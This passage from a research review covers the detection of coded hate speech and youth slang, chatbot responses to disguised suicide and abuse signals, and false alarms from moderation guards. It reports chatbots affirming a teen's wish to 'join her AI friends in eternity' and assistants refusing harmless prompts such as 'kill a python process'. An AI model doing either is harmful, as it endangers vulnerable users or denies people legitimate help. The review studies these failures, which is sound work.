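Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They gave the model a term, its coded meaning and about ten passages, and asked which passages used the term as code. They repeated each request several times and kept only the answers that never changed. On 124 hand-labeled passages covering 13 terms, GPT-4 reached a precision of 96.2 percent this way. Recall was lower, because the method discards a coded passage if the model's answers vary. Gemini and Mixtral were less suitable for this moderation task, partly because their safety measures sometimes made them decline to discuss passages containing words such as "terrorists" or "fatherless".

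The researchers ran GPT-4 three times on more than 100,000 randomly chosen passages. It consistently labeled 16,550 of them as coded, 13,220 from Reddit and 3,330 from Congress, and these became the Silent Signals dataset. The researchers checked 400 of these examples by hand and found a precision of 85.3 percent. At that rate, about 2,400 examples in the dataset are wrong.

Precision was roughly ten points lower than in the small test, which covered 13 terms compared with the dataset's 298. Coded uses were probably also rarer among the random passages, which lowers precision.

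Some errors were passages that used the term as code, but with a meaning that wasn't in the glossary. The glossary lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle, but one Reddit user applied it to liberals after a cartoon film. Most of the others were what Kruk and colleagues call referential speech, which mentions the coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned of unease in the Muslim world that the campaign against terrorists would become a war against Islam. She was criticizing the association between Muslims and terrorism, but GPT-4 labeled the passage a dog whistle.

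The validation covered only passages that GPT-4 had labeled as coded, so it does not show how many of the more than 80,000 passages the method left out were also coded. Researchers can use the dataset as a source of examples, but counts based on it will miss an unknown share of coded uses.

### Finding terms that nobody has listed

Silent Signals starts from known terms, so it can't find new ones. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) sets a task called FETCH, in which a system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in them, and has to find the rest. The assumption is that people who use one dog whistle tend to use others in similar posts.

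The researchers prepared three collections. The first was the Reddit part of Silent Signals, where every post is supposed to contain a dog whistle. The second was about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third was 7 million tweets, 1 million of which contained a glossary term. One in seven is probably a much higher share than a platform would find in ordinary traffic, although the researchers called the Twitter collection realistic.

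Their own method, EarShot, works in three steps:

1. A model converts every post into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that posts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. For each post containing a known dog whistle, the system retrieves the post with the closest vector.
3. The system extracts candidate terms from the retrieved posts. In the version called DIRECT, a language model lists any dog whistles it finds. In the version called PREDICT, a classifier first discards posts that don't seem hateful, and a keyword program then picks out the important words.

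Sasse and colleagues scored the systems with F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision because a person has to review the candidates:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table compares the best results of both versions with those of Word2Vec, the older word-similarity method. All figures are out of 100.

| Collection | Word2Vec F0.5 | PREDICT precision / recall | PREDICT F0.5 | DIRECT precision / recall | DIRECT F0.5 |
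|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9 | 14.9 / 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.3 / 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 / 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 10.0 / 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.9 / 60.3 | 1.2 |

EarShot beat the older methods on every collection, but the Twitter scores are too low for either version to be of much use alone. The percentages imply that PREDICT suggested about 20 terms, only two of which were among the 136 it should have found. DIRECT found 82 of the 136, but a reviewer would have had to go through roughly 8,700 suggestions to pick them out.

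No system found any emoji dog whistles. The systems also missed names with many innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and often missed recent terms, such as "jogger", which people began using as a racist code in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery. PREDICT tended to return open slurs because its first step keeps only posts that a hate speech classifier flags. Word2Vec found subtler terms on Gab, despite its lower score.

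The scores could be too low or too high. A real dog whistle that is missing from the glossary counts as an error, which makes precision look worse than it is. The glossary may also have been in the language models' training data, in which case the models recalled some of the terms they appeared to discover.

### Whether newer models benefit from knowing the community

If meaning depends on the speaker and the setting, supplying that information should help. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the in-group language of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. That language includes dog whistles but also a lot of slang that merely looks strange. Sociologists who study these groups labeled 3,050 candidate words from each forum.

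Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, was best at recognizing in-group words, with an F1 of 80.0 percent for Incels and 64.4 percent for Stormfront. Many Incels words share the same few parts, such as the suffix "-cel", which explains part of the difference. Without those words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0 percent.

Example posts helped Llama 3.3 explain in-group terms. Given only a term and a definition of in-group language, it correctly defined 44.7 percent of the Incels terms. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, it correctly defined 90.3 percent. With ten posts, it correctly defined 73.5 percent of the terms from Stormfront, whose users rely more on acronyms and symbols. Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the model received were about actual helicopters.

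When models had to decide whether a word was in-group language, example posts raised recall but lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues suggest that the models were more likely to label a word as in-group language because the prompt said where the posts came from. The forum is evidence about what a word means, but a model can give it too much weight and mistake ordinary conversation for code.

Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, tested whether the account name helps open models judge posts. They gave the models 803 Facebook and Telegram posts, with and without the name. The name should help a model judge a quotation correctly when, for example, it was posted by the weekly newspaper *Jüdische Allgemeine*, which often reports on antisemitic incidents but is very unlikely to endorse them.

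| Model | F1 without the account name | F1 with the account name |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 70b | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 32b | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 27b | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The names helped most of the older models a little but made almost no difference to the newest ones, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. Wiedemann and Wehrend think these newest models can tell from the text alone whether a post reports, criticizes or expresses antisemitism. They also write that names drastically reduced false positives, but in their results precision rose by no more than about four points for any model.

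The experiment is weaker evidence about dog whistles than about quotation. The researchers collected posts by searching for words such as "Jude" (Jew), "Israel" and "Zion", so their sample would not have included posts that used only a code word. The account name might still matter a great deal for such posts, because the text would contain fewer clues.

### How a code reaches a wider audience

The audience for a dog whistle changes over time. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes this life cycle using two terms from medical testing, sensitivity and specificity. Most insiders would understand a sensitive dog whistle, and few outsiders would understand a specific one. As a term spreads, it would tend to become more sensitive and less specific.

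"Willie Horton" went through the whole cycle quickly. Horton, a Black man, committed rape while on leave from prison, and a television advertisement for George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign used the case to appeal to white voters' fears. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that very conservative members of Congress used the name in 1988, but that its use soon shifted toward more liberal members, by which time it no longer worked as a dog whistle.

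Other terms last for decades. In *Dog whistling far-right code words*, Åkerlund (2021) studied 2,336 uses of the Swedish expression "culture enricher" from 1999 to 2020. It began as a neo-Nazi term and spread to other websites, where people used it to discreetly signal that they identified with discontented white Swedes.

In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this kind of movement between two Swedish forums. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, while Familjeliv is mainly about family life. They followed the terms "enrich", "globalist" and "re-migration", the last of which can mean voluntary return or, to insiders, deportation. To find out what people understood by such terms, they used a survey in which 900 Swedes replaced each one with words that kept the sentence's meaning.

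The replacements that matched the coded meaning gave a vector I for each term. The forum posts that used the term in a given quarter gave another vector, w. Boholm and colleagues defined the term's intensity as

intensity = 1 − arccos(sim(I, w)) / π

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Intensity is close to 1 when people write about "re-migration" much as they would write about deportation. Past changes on Flashback helped to predict changes on Familjeliv, but not the other way around.

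We would expect this if codes move from more radical communities to less radical ones, but the data from Familjeliv are thin. "Globalist" appeared there only 122 times between 2010 and 2024, or about twice a quarter, and the researchers had to fill in values for quarters when nobody used it. Both forums could also have been following a third source, with Flashback reacting faster.

Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe hand-sorted TikTok comments on a January 2025 *Daily Mail* video about a gesture Elon Musk made at an event for President Trump's inauguration. According to VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), some users posted coded references to Nazism in emojis and numbers, and others helped the codes spread by explaining to newcomers how to use them correctly. A moderator or a model could learn from the same explanations. The researchers chose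 one very popular and provocative video, with 131,000 comments, so their findings don't show how common such codes are on TikTok.

They also found commenters using the watermelon emoji, a Palestinian symbol, as a racist reference to Black people, so a filter can't assign it a single meaning across the platform.

### Which label is correct

Researchers need correct labels to measure a filter's accuracy, but they disagree about what makes a label correct for a dog whistle. The label could be based on what the speaker intended, what insiders understood, or how the message is likely to affect its readers. These standards usually produce the same label for an open insult but can produce different ones for a dog whistle.

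Intent is the hardest thing to establish, because a dog whistle lets the speaker deny it, though many people would say it matters most. Kruk and colleagues cite some scholars who treat intent as essential and others who accept unintentional dog whistles, where a speaker repeats a phrase without knowing its history.

The choice of standard considerably changes the measured precision of Silent Signals. The table applies three standards to the 400 checked examples. The third row is an estimate based on the statement that the vast majority of the remaining errors were referential or unintentional uses.

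| What counts as a correct example | Correct, of 400 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker uses the meaning in the glossary as code | 341 | 85.3% |
| The speaker uses any coded meaning | about 358 | 89.4% |
| The coded meaning is present, whatever the speaker's purpose | at least about 379 | about 95% or more |

GPT-4's answers are the same in all three rows. The last standard might suit a historian tracing an idea through congressional speeches, but a platform that removed posts by that standard would also remove criticism of racism.

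Insiders' understanding is easier to study than intent, but insiders have little reason to help. Mendelsohn and colleagues were outsiders to nearly all the groups in their glossary, and they point out that explaining a code to researchers would make it less useful to the people who rely on it. De Kock and colleagues avoided the problem by asking experts whether a word would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. This question works well for finding in-group language, but a yes doesn't mean the post is harmful, since members also use their slang to discuss ordinary things.

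Perspective API uses a version of the third standard. Its score estimates the probability that a reader would perceive a text as toxic. If only one reader in ten recognizes a dog whistle and everyone else finds the post harmless, a score of 0.1 is correct by that standard but a serious error by the standard of intent. The low scores that Mendelsohn and colleagues measured may therefore be partly due to what the tool was built to predict. Under the third standard, the correct label can also change as a code becomes widely known, even if its users still mean the same thing by it.

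A majority vote among annotators has a similar effect. If only one of three annotators knows what "Suédois" means, the vote records the comment as harmless. A model that misses the code then gets credit for a correct answer, and one that recognizes it gets a false positive.

Even annotators who work from the same detailed rules disagree. In the German study, a specialist in antisemitism and a non-specialist gave the same label to about 86 percent of 400 posts. The best model agreed with the specialist on 88 percent of the full set, about as often as the non-specialist did. A higher score might mean that the model had learned the specialist's judgments on disputed cases rather than become better at detection.

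The rules are also disputed. Wiedemann and Wehrend based theirs on the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, which critics say blurs the line between antisemitism and legitimate criticism of Israel. They considered a rival definition, the Jerusalem Declaration, but thought it difficult to apply to large datasets because it relies on context and intent that posts usually don't reveal. Their rules count accusations that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza as antisemitic, and this became the largest category on Facebook after October 7, 2023. They acknowledge that more and more observers consider the accusation justified, but argue that it probably wasn't yet true in the months they studied. A different rule for that category could change both the measured rise in antisemitism and the models' accuracy.

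## How chat assistants respond to slang about danger and distress

A chat assistant has to answer a message, not just label it as a filter does. Suppose a fifteen-year-old types "failed chem again lol, kinda wanna unalive". To reply well, the assistant must recognize that "unalive" here means killing oneself and that the writer may be at risk, not just complaining about an exam. It must then respond as its developers trained it to, for instance by asking directly about suicidal thoughts and helping the writer reach someone they trust.

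An assistant that doesn't understand the slang can't offer the support the user needs, and may suggest a revision schedule instead. One that understands the slang but doesn't connect it with risk may treat the message as ordinary and joke back. An assistant that recognizes the risk can still respond badly, by refusing curtly or by offering sympathy without addressing the danger.

Sometimes the rest of the message reveals the risk even if the model doesn't know the slang. Let u be the probability that the assistant understands the term, r the probability that it recognizes the risk if it does, s the probability that it recognizes the risk if it doesn't, and a the probability of a suitable reply once it has recognized the risk. Ignoring suitable replies that come about by luck,

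P(suitable reply) = [u · r + (1 − u) · s] · a

With the invented values u = 0.6, r = 0.9, s = 0.4 and a = 0.8, the result is 56 percent. Teaching the model the term would raise u to 1 and the result to 72 percent, and the remaining failures would have causes other than vocabulary.

It is often hard to tell from a chatbot's reply whether it misunderstood a phrase or understood it and still responded badly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the support service Crisis Text Line, describes a test in which researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity". Thirty percent of the chatbots supported the idea. The reviewers conclude that these chatbots missed a euphemism for suicide, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might have given the same reply even if it could explain the phrase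 when asked.

### Whether models understand young people's slang

In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 to 2024. Mehta, whose listed affiliation is a California middle school, collected the expressions from games, social media and video platforms. The models had to explain each expression's meaning, say how it might vary between platforms, and identify possible safety concerns. The researchers also tested 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and 24 young people aged 11 to 14.

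The first three columns of scores cover those tasks, and the last three show how well the models detected particular kinds of risk. All figures are percentages.

| Group | Basic meaning | Context | Safety | Direct risks | Masked risks | Risks from changed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | – | – | – |
| Moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 | – | – | – |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 | – | – | – |
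| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 48.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 38.2 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 69.3 | 42.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 32.3 |

The models did about as well as the adults, and the best of them did better than both adult groups on context and safety. All four had more trouble with masked risks than with open insults. "Let him cook", for example, can praise a skilled player or mock a bad one. They also had trouble with acronyms whose meaning had changed, such as "kys", which the paper traces to "know your self" and which now means "kill yourself". The models identified the current meaning of such acronyms 32 percent of the time, and the moderators 28 percent.

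The young people's lead comes partly from the test's design, because the researchers scored the models against interpretations that young people had validated. The groups also did different tasks. The young people explained expressions in their own words with screenshots to help, parents filled in an online questionnaire, and moderators judged test cases that were often borderline. Some of GPT-4's scores are also hard to reconcile. Its overall context score is 52.3 percent, but a separate breakdown of its "context understanding" gives 67.3 for gaming, 65.8 for social media and 59.4 for mixed contexts. Those three scores average 64.2, the same as its score for basic meaning, so the breakdown may belong to that measure.

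This test measured comprehension and moderation judgments, and no model had to reply to a young person. The prompts included an instruction to look for safety concerns, which a message from a user in distress wouldn't include. Most of the risky expressions were things people say to or about others, such as taunts, rather than ways of disclosing their own distress. All four models are now old, so the scores don't measure how current assistants perform. Newer models still have trouble with words from after their training cutoffs, though, as Kim and colleagues found with Korean neologisms.

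### Recognizing the risk

More recently, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the language model GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager, with instructions to use short, casual messages and shorthand. Another model assessed the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the scenarios with and without a standing instruction, based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, that told the chatbot the user was a teenager and to put safety first.

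| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The instruction greatly reduced behavior that it specifically discouraged, but it didn't help the chatbots respond to indirect signs of suicide risk. Each scenario had several versions, such as ones in which the teenager accepted or declined help, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them. These rates therefore do not mean that half of all replies were unsafe.

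Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they generated before replying. At the start of a conversation, this reasoning almost always mentioned the warning sign that clinicians had flagged, but in 30 percent of cases it didn't treat the sign as a risk. That looks like a failure to recognize the risk, although a model can also repeat a phrase without understanding it.

Chatbots also often failed after recognizing a risk. When a chatbot did not identify the risk in its reasoning, 66 percent of replies failed the criterion. When it identified the risk but didn't plan every required action, 58 percent still failed, compared with 14 percent when it planned them all. Sometimes a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. The comparison is only suggestive, because the risks that chatbots recognized may have been easier to handle, and another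 model did the labeling.

Mock and colleagues didn't compare slang with plain wording, so we can't tell how many failures the casual language caused. The conversations also probably contained little of the newest slang, because GPT-5.6 Terra could use only slang it had learned or made up.

In other tests, assistants missed risk even without slang to decode. Zuromski and colleagues cite one in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges. Chatbots responded inappropriately to such indirect prompts at least 20 percent of the time. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a model's first reply had an 85 percent chance of acknowledging risk when the user mentioned past self-injury, but only a 27 percent chance when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts.

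Current assistants can do well when the danger is clearer. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked a simulated teenage girl about suicidal intent in their first reply. But in tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, safeguards weakened as conversations went on, and the chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", the small warning signs a teenager had given. A slang term could be one of those signs, and missing it would matter more if the others were faint too.

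An assistant also can't treat every such word as an emergency. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* analyzed what young people typed on their phones. Between 0.06 and 0.39 percent of entries contained suicide-related language, and most of those didn't express a current wish to die or self-harm. A word list made for young people found suicide-related entries better than a language model given a few examples, so knowing their vocabulary can still help. But the researchers thought it would be difficult to build a word list that identifies genuine intent.

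### What safety training teaches assistants to do

Developers can teach a model to respond safely to slang by including it in the training examples. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did this in 12 European languages. They had a language model write harmful requests in ten styles, including "in youth slang". They paired each request with a refusal and a harmful answer, then trained two Llama models to prefer the refusal. Other developers had already removed the refusal behavior from both models. After training on all 12 languages, the larger model's rate of harmful answers fell from 67.9 to 0.5 percent.

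The researchers give no results by style, so the effect on requests in slang is unknown. The generator could also ignore a style that didn't suit the request. A reviewer checked 100 examples in each language and found that 61 to 88 per language matched the intended style.

The selection process may also have removed the most useful slang. The researchers kept a request only if two guard classifiers both labeled it unsafe, which could have excluded slang that either one misclassified. A language model wrote the requests, so the slang couldn't be newer than the model's training data unless the model invented it.

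Training on these examples would do little to help a young person in distress. Only 35 of the 2,889 training examples in each language concerned suicide and self-harm, and only three or four of those would be in youth slang if the examples were spread evenly across styles. The preferred answer was always a refusal, which is appropriate when someone asks how to hurt another person, but a teenager who says they want to die may not be asking for anything an assistant could refuse.

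Developers' safety categories have a similar gap. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety classifiers, policies and tests. Of the 144 with clear enough definitions, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the effects on them. None covers a child who reveals that another person is hurting them. Llama Guard's current self-harm category, for instance, covers responses that encourage self-harm, so an assistant that ignored a child's disclosure might not break any rule.

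Egal and Taskin also sent five invented disclosures to six assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. In one, a child mentions violence at home while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 replies contained the open, non-leading follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six assistants identified the harm when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. However, the two researchers initially disagreed on the score for each of those six replies, so this result depends on how they settled their disagreement.

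The same gap affects grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. The vocabulary changes, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that the behavior recurs in every language: building trust, isolating the child, asking for secrecy and testing whether the child will comply. An assistant could therefore recognize danger in a child's account of an online friend without knowing all the slang, but it would still need training in how to reply.

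The wording of the reply matters too. A child-safety expert interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) said that young people often understate harm to protect themselves, and that if a reply calls their situation "abuse" or "neglect", "they will run away from it". An assistant might therefore decode a slang term correctly and still drive the young person away by restating it in clinical language.

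### Tests with current slang

The most direct test of how assistants handle recent slang comes from Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) describes how the company sent prompts in eight risk areas to three unnamed free chatbots. The chatbots responded better to obvious distress than to coded risk. When a user asked for a message to leave behind, in terms that suggested a crisis, two chatbots refused and offered support, while the third treated it as an ordinary writing task. One chatbot misunderstood slang for an intimate act but still answered suitably, discouraging the user from pressuring anyone.

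All three chatbots failed on a prompt that hid an attempt to find minors for sexual exploitation. They took it for a question about games or cryptocurrency and suggested online communities to visit. Alice had combined several coded terms and designed the prompt to look confusing, so many adults would probably have misunderstood it too. But a chatbot that can't understand a request can ask what the user means before suggesting a community. The test was very small, and Alice has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. Alice also reports no plain-language versions of the prompts, so we can't tell how much the slang contributed to the failures.

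No published study appears to have compared an assistant's responses to slang from different dates. Zuromski and colleagues found that the field lacks tools for tracking, over time, safety failures that affect young people, and that none of the studies they reviewed used real conversations between young people and chatbots.

A proper test would need several versions of each message that differ only in the key term. The table gives invented examples for a model whose training data ended in 2018, before "unalive" was common.

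| Version | Example | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | "kinda wanna kill myself" | How well the assistant responds without slang |
| Slang from before the cutoff | "kinda wanna kms" | The effect of slang it could have learned |
| Slang from after the cutoff | "kinda wanna unalive" | The additional effect of new slang |
| Harmless use of the new slang | "that exam unalived me" | Whether it overreacts to the word |

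Young people who use the terms would need to confirm what they mean and when they became common. Researchers would ask the assistant to define each term in a separate conversation, because asking for the definition first could make it more likely to detect the risk. Clinicians would then judge whether the assistant detected the danger and whether its reply was suitable. Together, the definitions and the clinicians' judgments would show whether the assistant had misunderstood the term, missed the danger, or responded poorly to it.

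The test would also need far more than eight messages. Suppose 80 percent of replies to plain messages are suitable and researchers want to detect a drop to 70 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, a comparison of two separate groups needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

messages in each. Using matched versions of the same message would probably reduce that number.

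Finally, the researchers would have to repeat the test every few months with the old terms and newly coined ones, recording the model version and whether it could search the web. If replies to the old terms changed, the assistant itself had probably changed. If those replies stayed the same while replies to the newest terms got worse, the likely cause would be the change in slang. They would also have to keep the test messages private, or later models could learn them in training.

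## When harmless speech is flagged

CyberWell's *Policy Recommendations* (2025), a submission by a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, describes people who use the juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A platform that adds the emoji to a list of hateful symbols will catch some of those posts, but it will also flag parents' posts about packed lunches. Teaching a filter any new code can cause it to flag harmless posts, especially if the word or symbol keeps its ordinary meaning.

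The error can also spread beyond the listed word. Hatebase, a public collection of hate terms, lists "India" as a slur, although nearly everyone who writes it means the country. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) warns that software that extends such a list with similar words would add the names of other countries.

Changing a rule, like adding a word to a filter, can cause harmless posts to be flagged. According to JTA (2023), a Jewish news agency, Meta mistakenly removed far more educational posts when it banned Holocaust denial in 2020. Lessons about the Holocaust and denials of it share much of their vocabulary.

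### What the 76 percent figure measures

Franzese and colleagues write that keyword matching has produced false positive rates as high as 76 percent, citing *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). But the 76 percent in that paper is the share of tweets that most labelers judged offensive but not hateful. Davidson and colleagues sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained Hatebase terms and had at least three crowd workers label each one. The majority label was hate speech for 5 percent of the tweets and neither hateful nor offensive for 16.6 percent.

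If a word list treated all of these tweets as hate speech, about 95 percent of its flags would be wrong, which is a precision of about 5 percent. The sample can't be used to calculate a false positive rate because it contained no harmless tweets without a listed term. A platform that banned all offensive language would count most of that 95 percent as correct. The clearest mistakes are in the 16.6 percent, which included tweets with words such as "bird" and "charlie".

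These results are for a word list on old tweets, so they don't show how a current guard performs. The paper also presents a trained classifier, whose errors are still instructive. It mistook only about 5 percent of the offensive tweets and 2 percent of the innocuous ones for hate speech. Yet only 44 percent of the tweets it labeled hate speech were hate speech, because offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by about fifteen to one.

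### People who disguise harmless posts

Many people who use algospeak are discussing suicide, sexual health or abuse for good reasons. Dash describes people writing "grape", or using the grape emoji, in conversations about a rape case at Cornell University. Dash acknowledges that the penalty they fear for writing "rape" may not exist, but says "no one is actually willing to find out".

Platforms make mistakes with posts on these subjects. The Oversight Board is a semi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 case in which the Board overturned Meta's original decision on an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva. After two cases about videos that condemned sexual harassment on buses, the Board told Meta to widen its exceptions for posts that raise awareness. It also warned that Meta could wrongly remove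 public interest posts during events such as Eating Disorders Awareness Week.

These cases give the fear some basis, but they don't show that a particular word triggered the decision or that a disguised spelling would have protected the post. They also concern Meta, while many of the best-known codes spread on TikTok. And because the Board selects its cases, they can't be used to estimate how common the mistakes are. Researchers could learn more by publishing pairs of posts that differ only in the disputed word and comparing how many people each one reaches.

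The disguises create problems too. As Dash points out, someone who uses a tool to hide posts about rape will still see the ones that say "grape". An overly strict filter can make the problem worse. If it removes survivors' posts, survivors will adopt a code, and if people with worse motives pick up the same code, the platform may block that too.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some people targeted by a slur use it among themselves, out of affection or pride. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Agreement within each community was low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers recruited participants through organizations for people in AI research, so other members of these communities might judge the posts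 differently.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then tested eight language models and moderation systems on the same posts. In about 59 percent of the posts, most annotators had judged the slur to be reclaimed. WildGuard, a guard from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Across the systems, agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. Results were worst for the slur against Black people.

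The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas a guard like WildGuard received only the post. AllenAI also designed WildGuard to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. And because the annotators agreed so little, even a very good reader could not closely match their majority vote. Still, a guard that flags every reclaimed use isn't distinguishing between the two meanings.

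Chance and Chang also tried telling the models what reclaimed use is. ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, improved most. Its F1 on reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy included a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang think the added sentence lowered scores generally rather than improving the guard's judgment. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests it may have done a little of both, but the guard would still miss more real abuse. Defining reclaimed use also helped GPT-4o but made Llama 3 worse.

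### Dialect and single words

Research reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the training labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A company that collects examples of new slang could therefore repeat the error if its annotators don't know who uses the slang.

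Chat models don't show the same pattern consistently. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 42 percent of prompts in African American English and 39 percent in standard English, while two other models refused almost none. Most refusals cited concerns about profiling or judging a person, which may have been reasonable. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), stating that the user was Black made refusals more likely, but writing the prompt in African American English removed nearly all of that increase.

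Assistants can also refuse harmless requests because of one alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studies such refusals in small open models. Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. "That exam unalived me" could cause the same mistake, but these experiments didn't test recent slang, so they don't show how often assistants refuse it.

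### False alarms from current guards

*Harm Is Behavioural* tested five open systems on harmless and hateful posts written to be easily mistaken for each other. The harmless posts included reclaimed slurs, friendly profanity and replies that quote hate speech to criticize it. The hateful posts contained no slurs or open insults. These are the English results.

| System | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
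|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one, so better detection doesn't always require more false alarms. PolyGuard missed almost nothing, but it flagged most of the harmless posts. The table counts only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label. When the researchers also counted "controversial" as a flag, the smaller version flagged between 78 and 85 percent of harmless posts in ten of the eleven languages they tested. An operator who automatically removed everything labeled "controversial" would silence a lot of legitimate speech.

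These rates are higher than a platform would see on ordinary posts, because the test consists of difficult cases. The researchers also used the three guards outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops detectors based on behavior rather than vocabulary, and they argue for that approach in their paper.

Guards raise fewer false alarms on broader tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its smaller guard flagged 4.3 percent of harmless items on an English benchmark and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones. Its developers checked the labels and concluded that 97 percent of the false alarms were real errors by the guard. But GLiGuard's developers thought debatable labels caused a notable portion of theirs, though their guard did sometimes flag educational mentions of sensitive subjects.

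A guard with a low false positive rate can also miss more harmful content. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own guards, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8 percent of harmless items, compared with 17.8 to 29.2 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard. But its F1 in English was 13 to 15 points below that of the vendor's larger guard, which flagged 9.8 percent of harmless items.

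### How many innocent posts for each harmful one

Suppose that 10,000 posts contain a certain term and that 2 percent of them use it harmfully. That makes 200 harmful posts and 9,800 harmless ones. With π as the harmful share, r as recall and f as the false positive rate, the number of innocent posts flagged for each harmful one is

(1 − π)f / (πr)

The first row below uses HaloGuard's benchmark results, and the second uses the larger Qwen3Guard's results on the difficult English posts. The third row shows a word list that contains the term and so flags every post.

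| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful posts flagged | Innocent posts flagged | Innocent per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, ordinary test | 90.5% | 4.3% | 181 | 421 | 2.3 |
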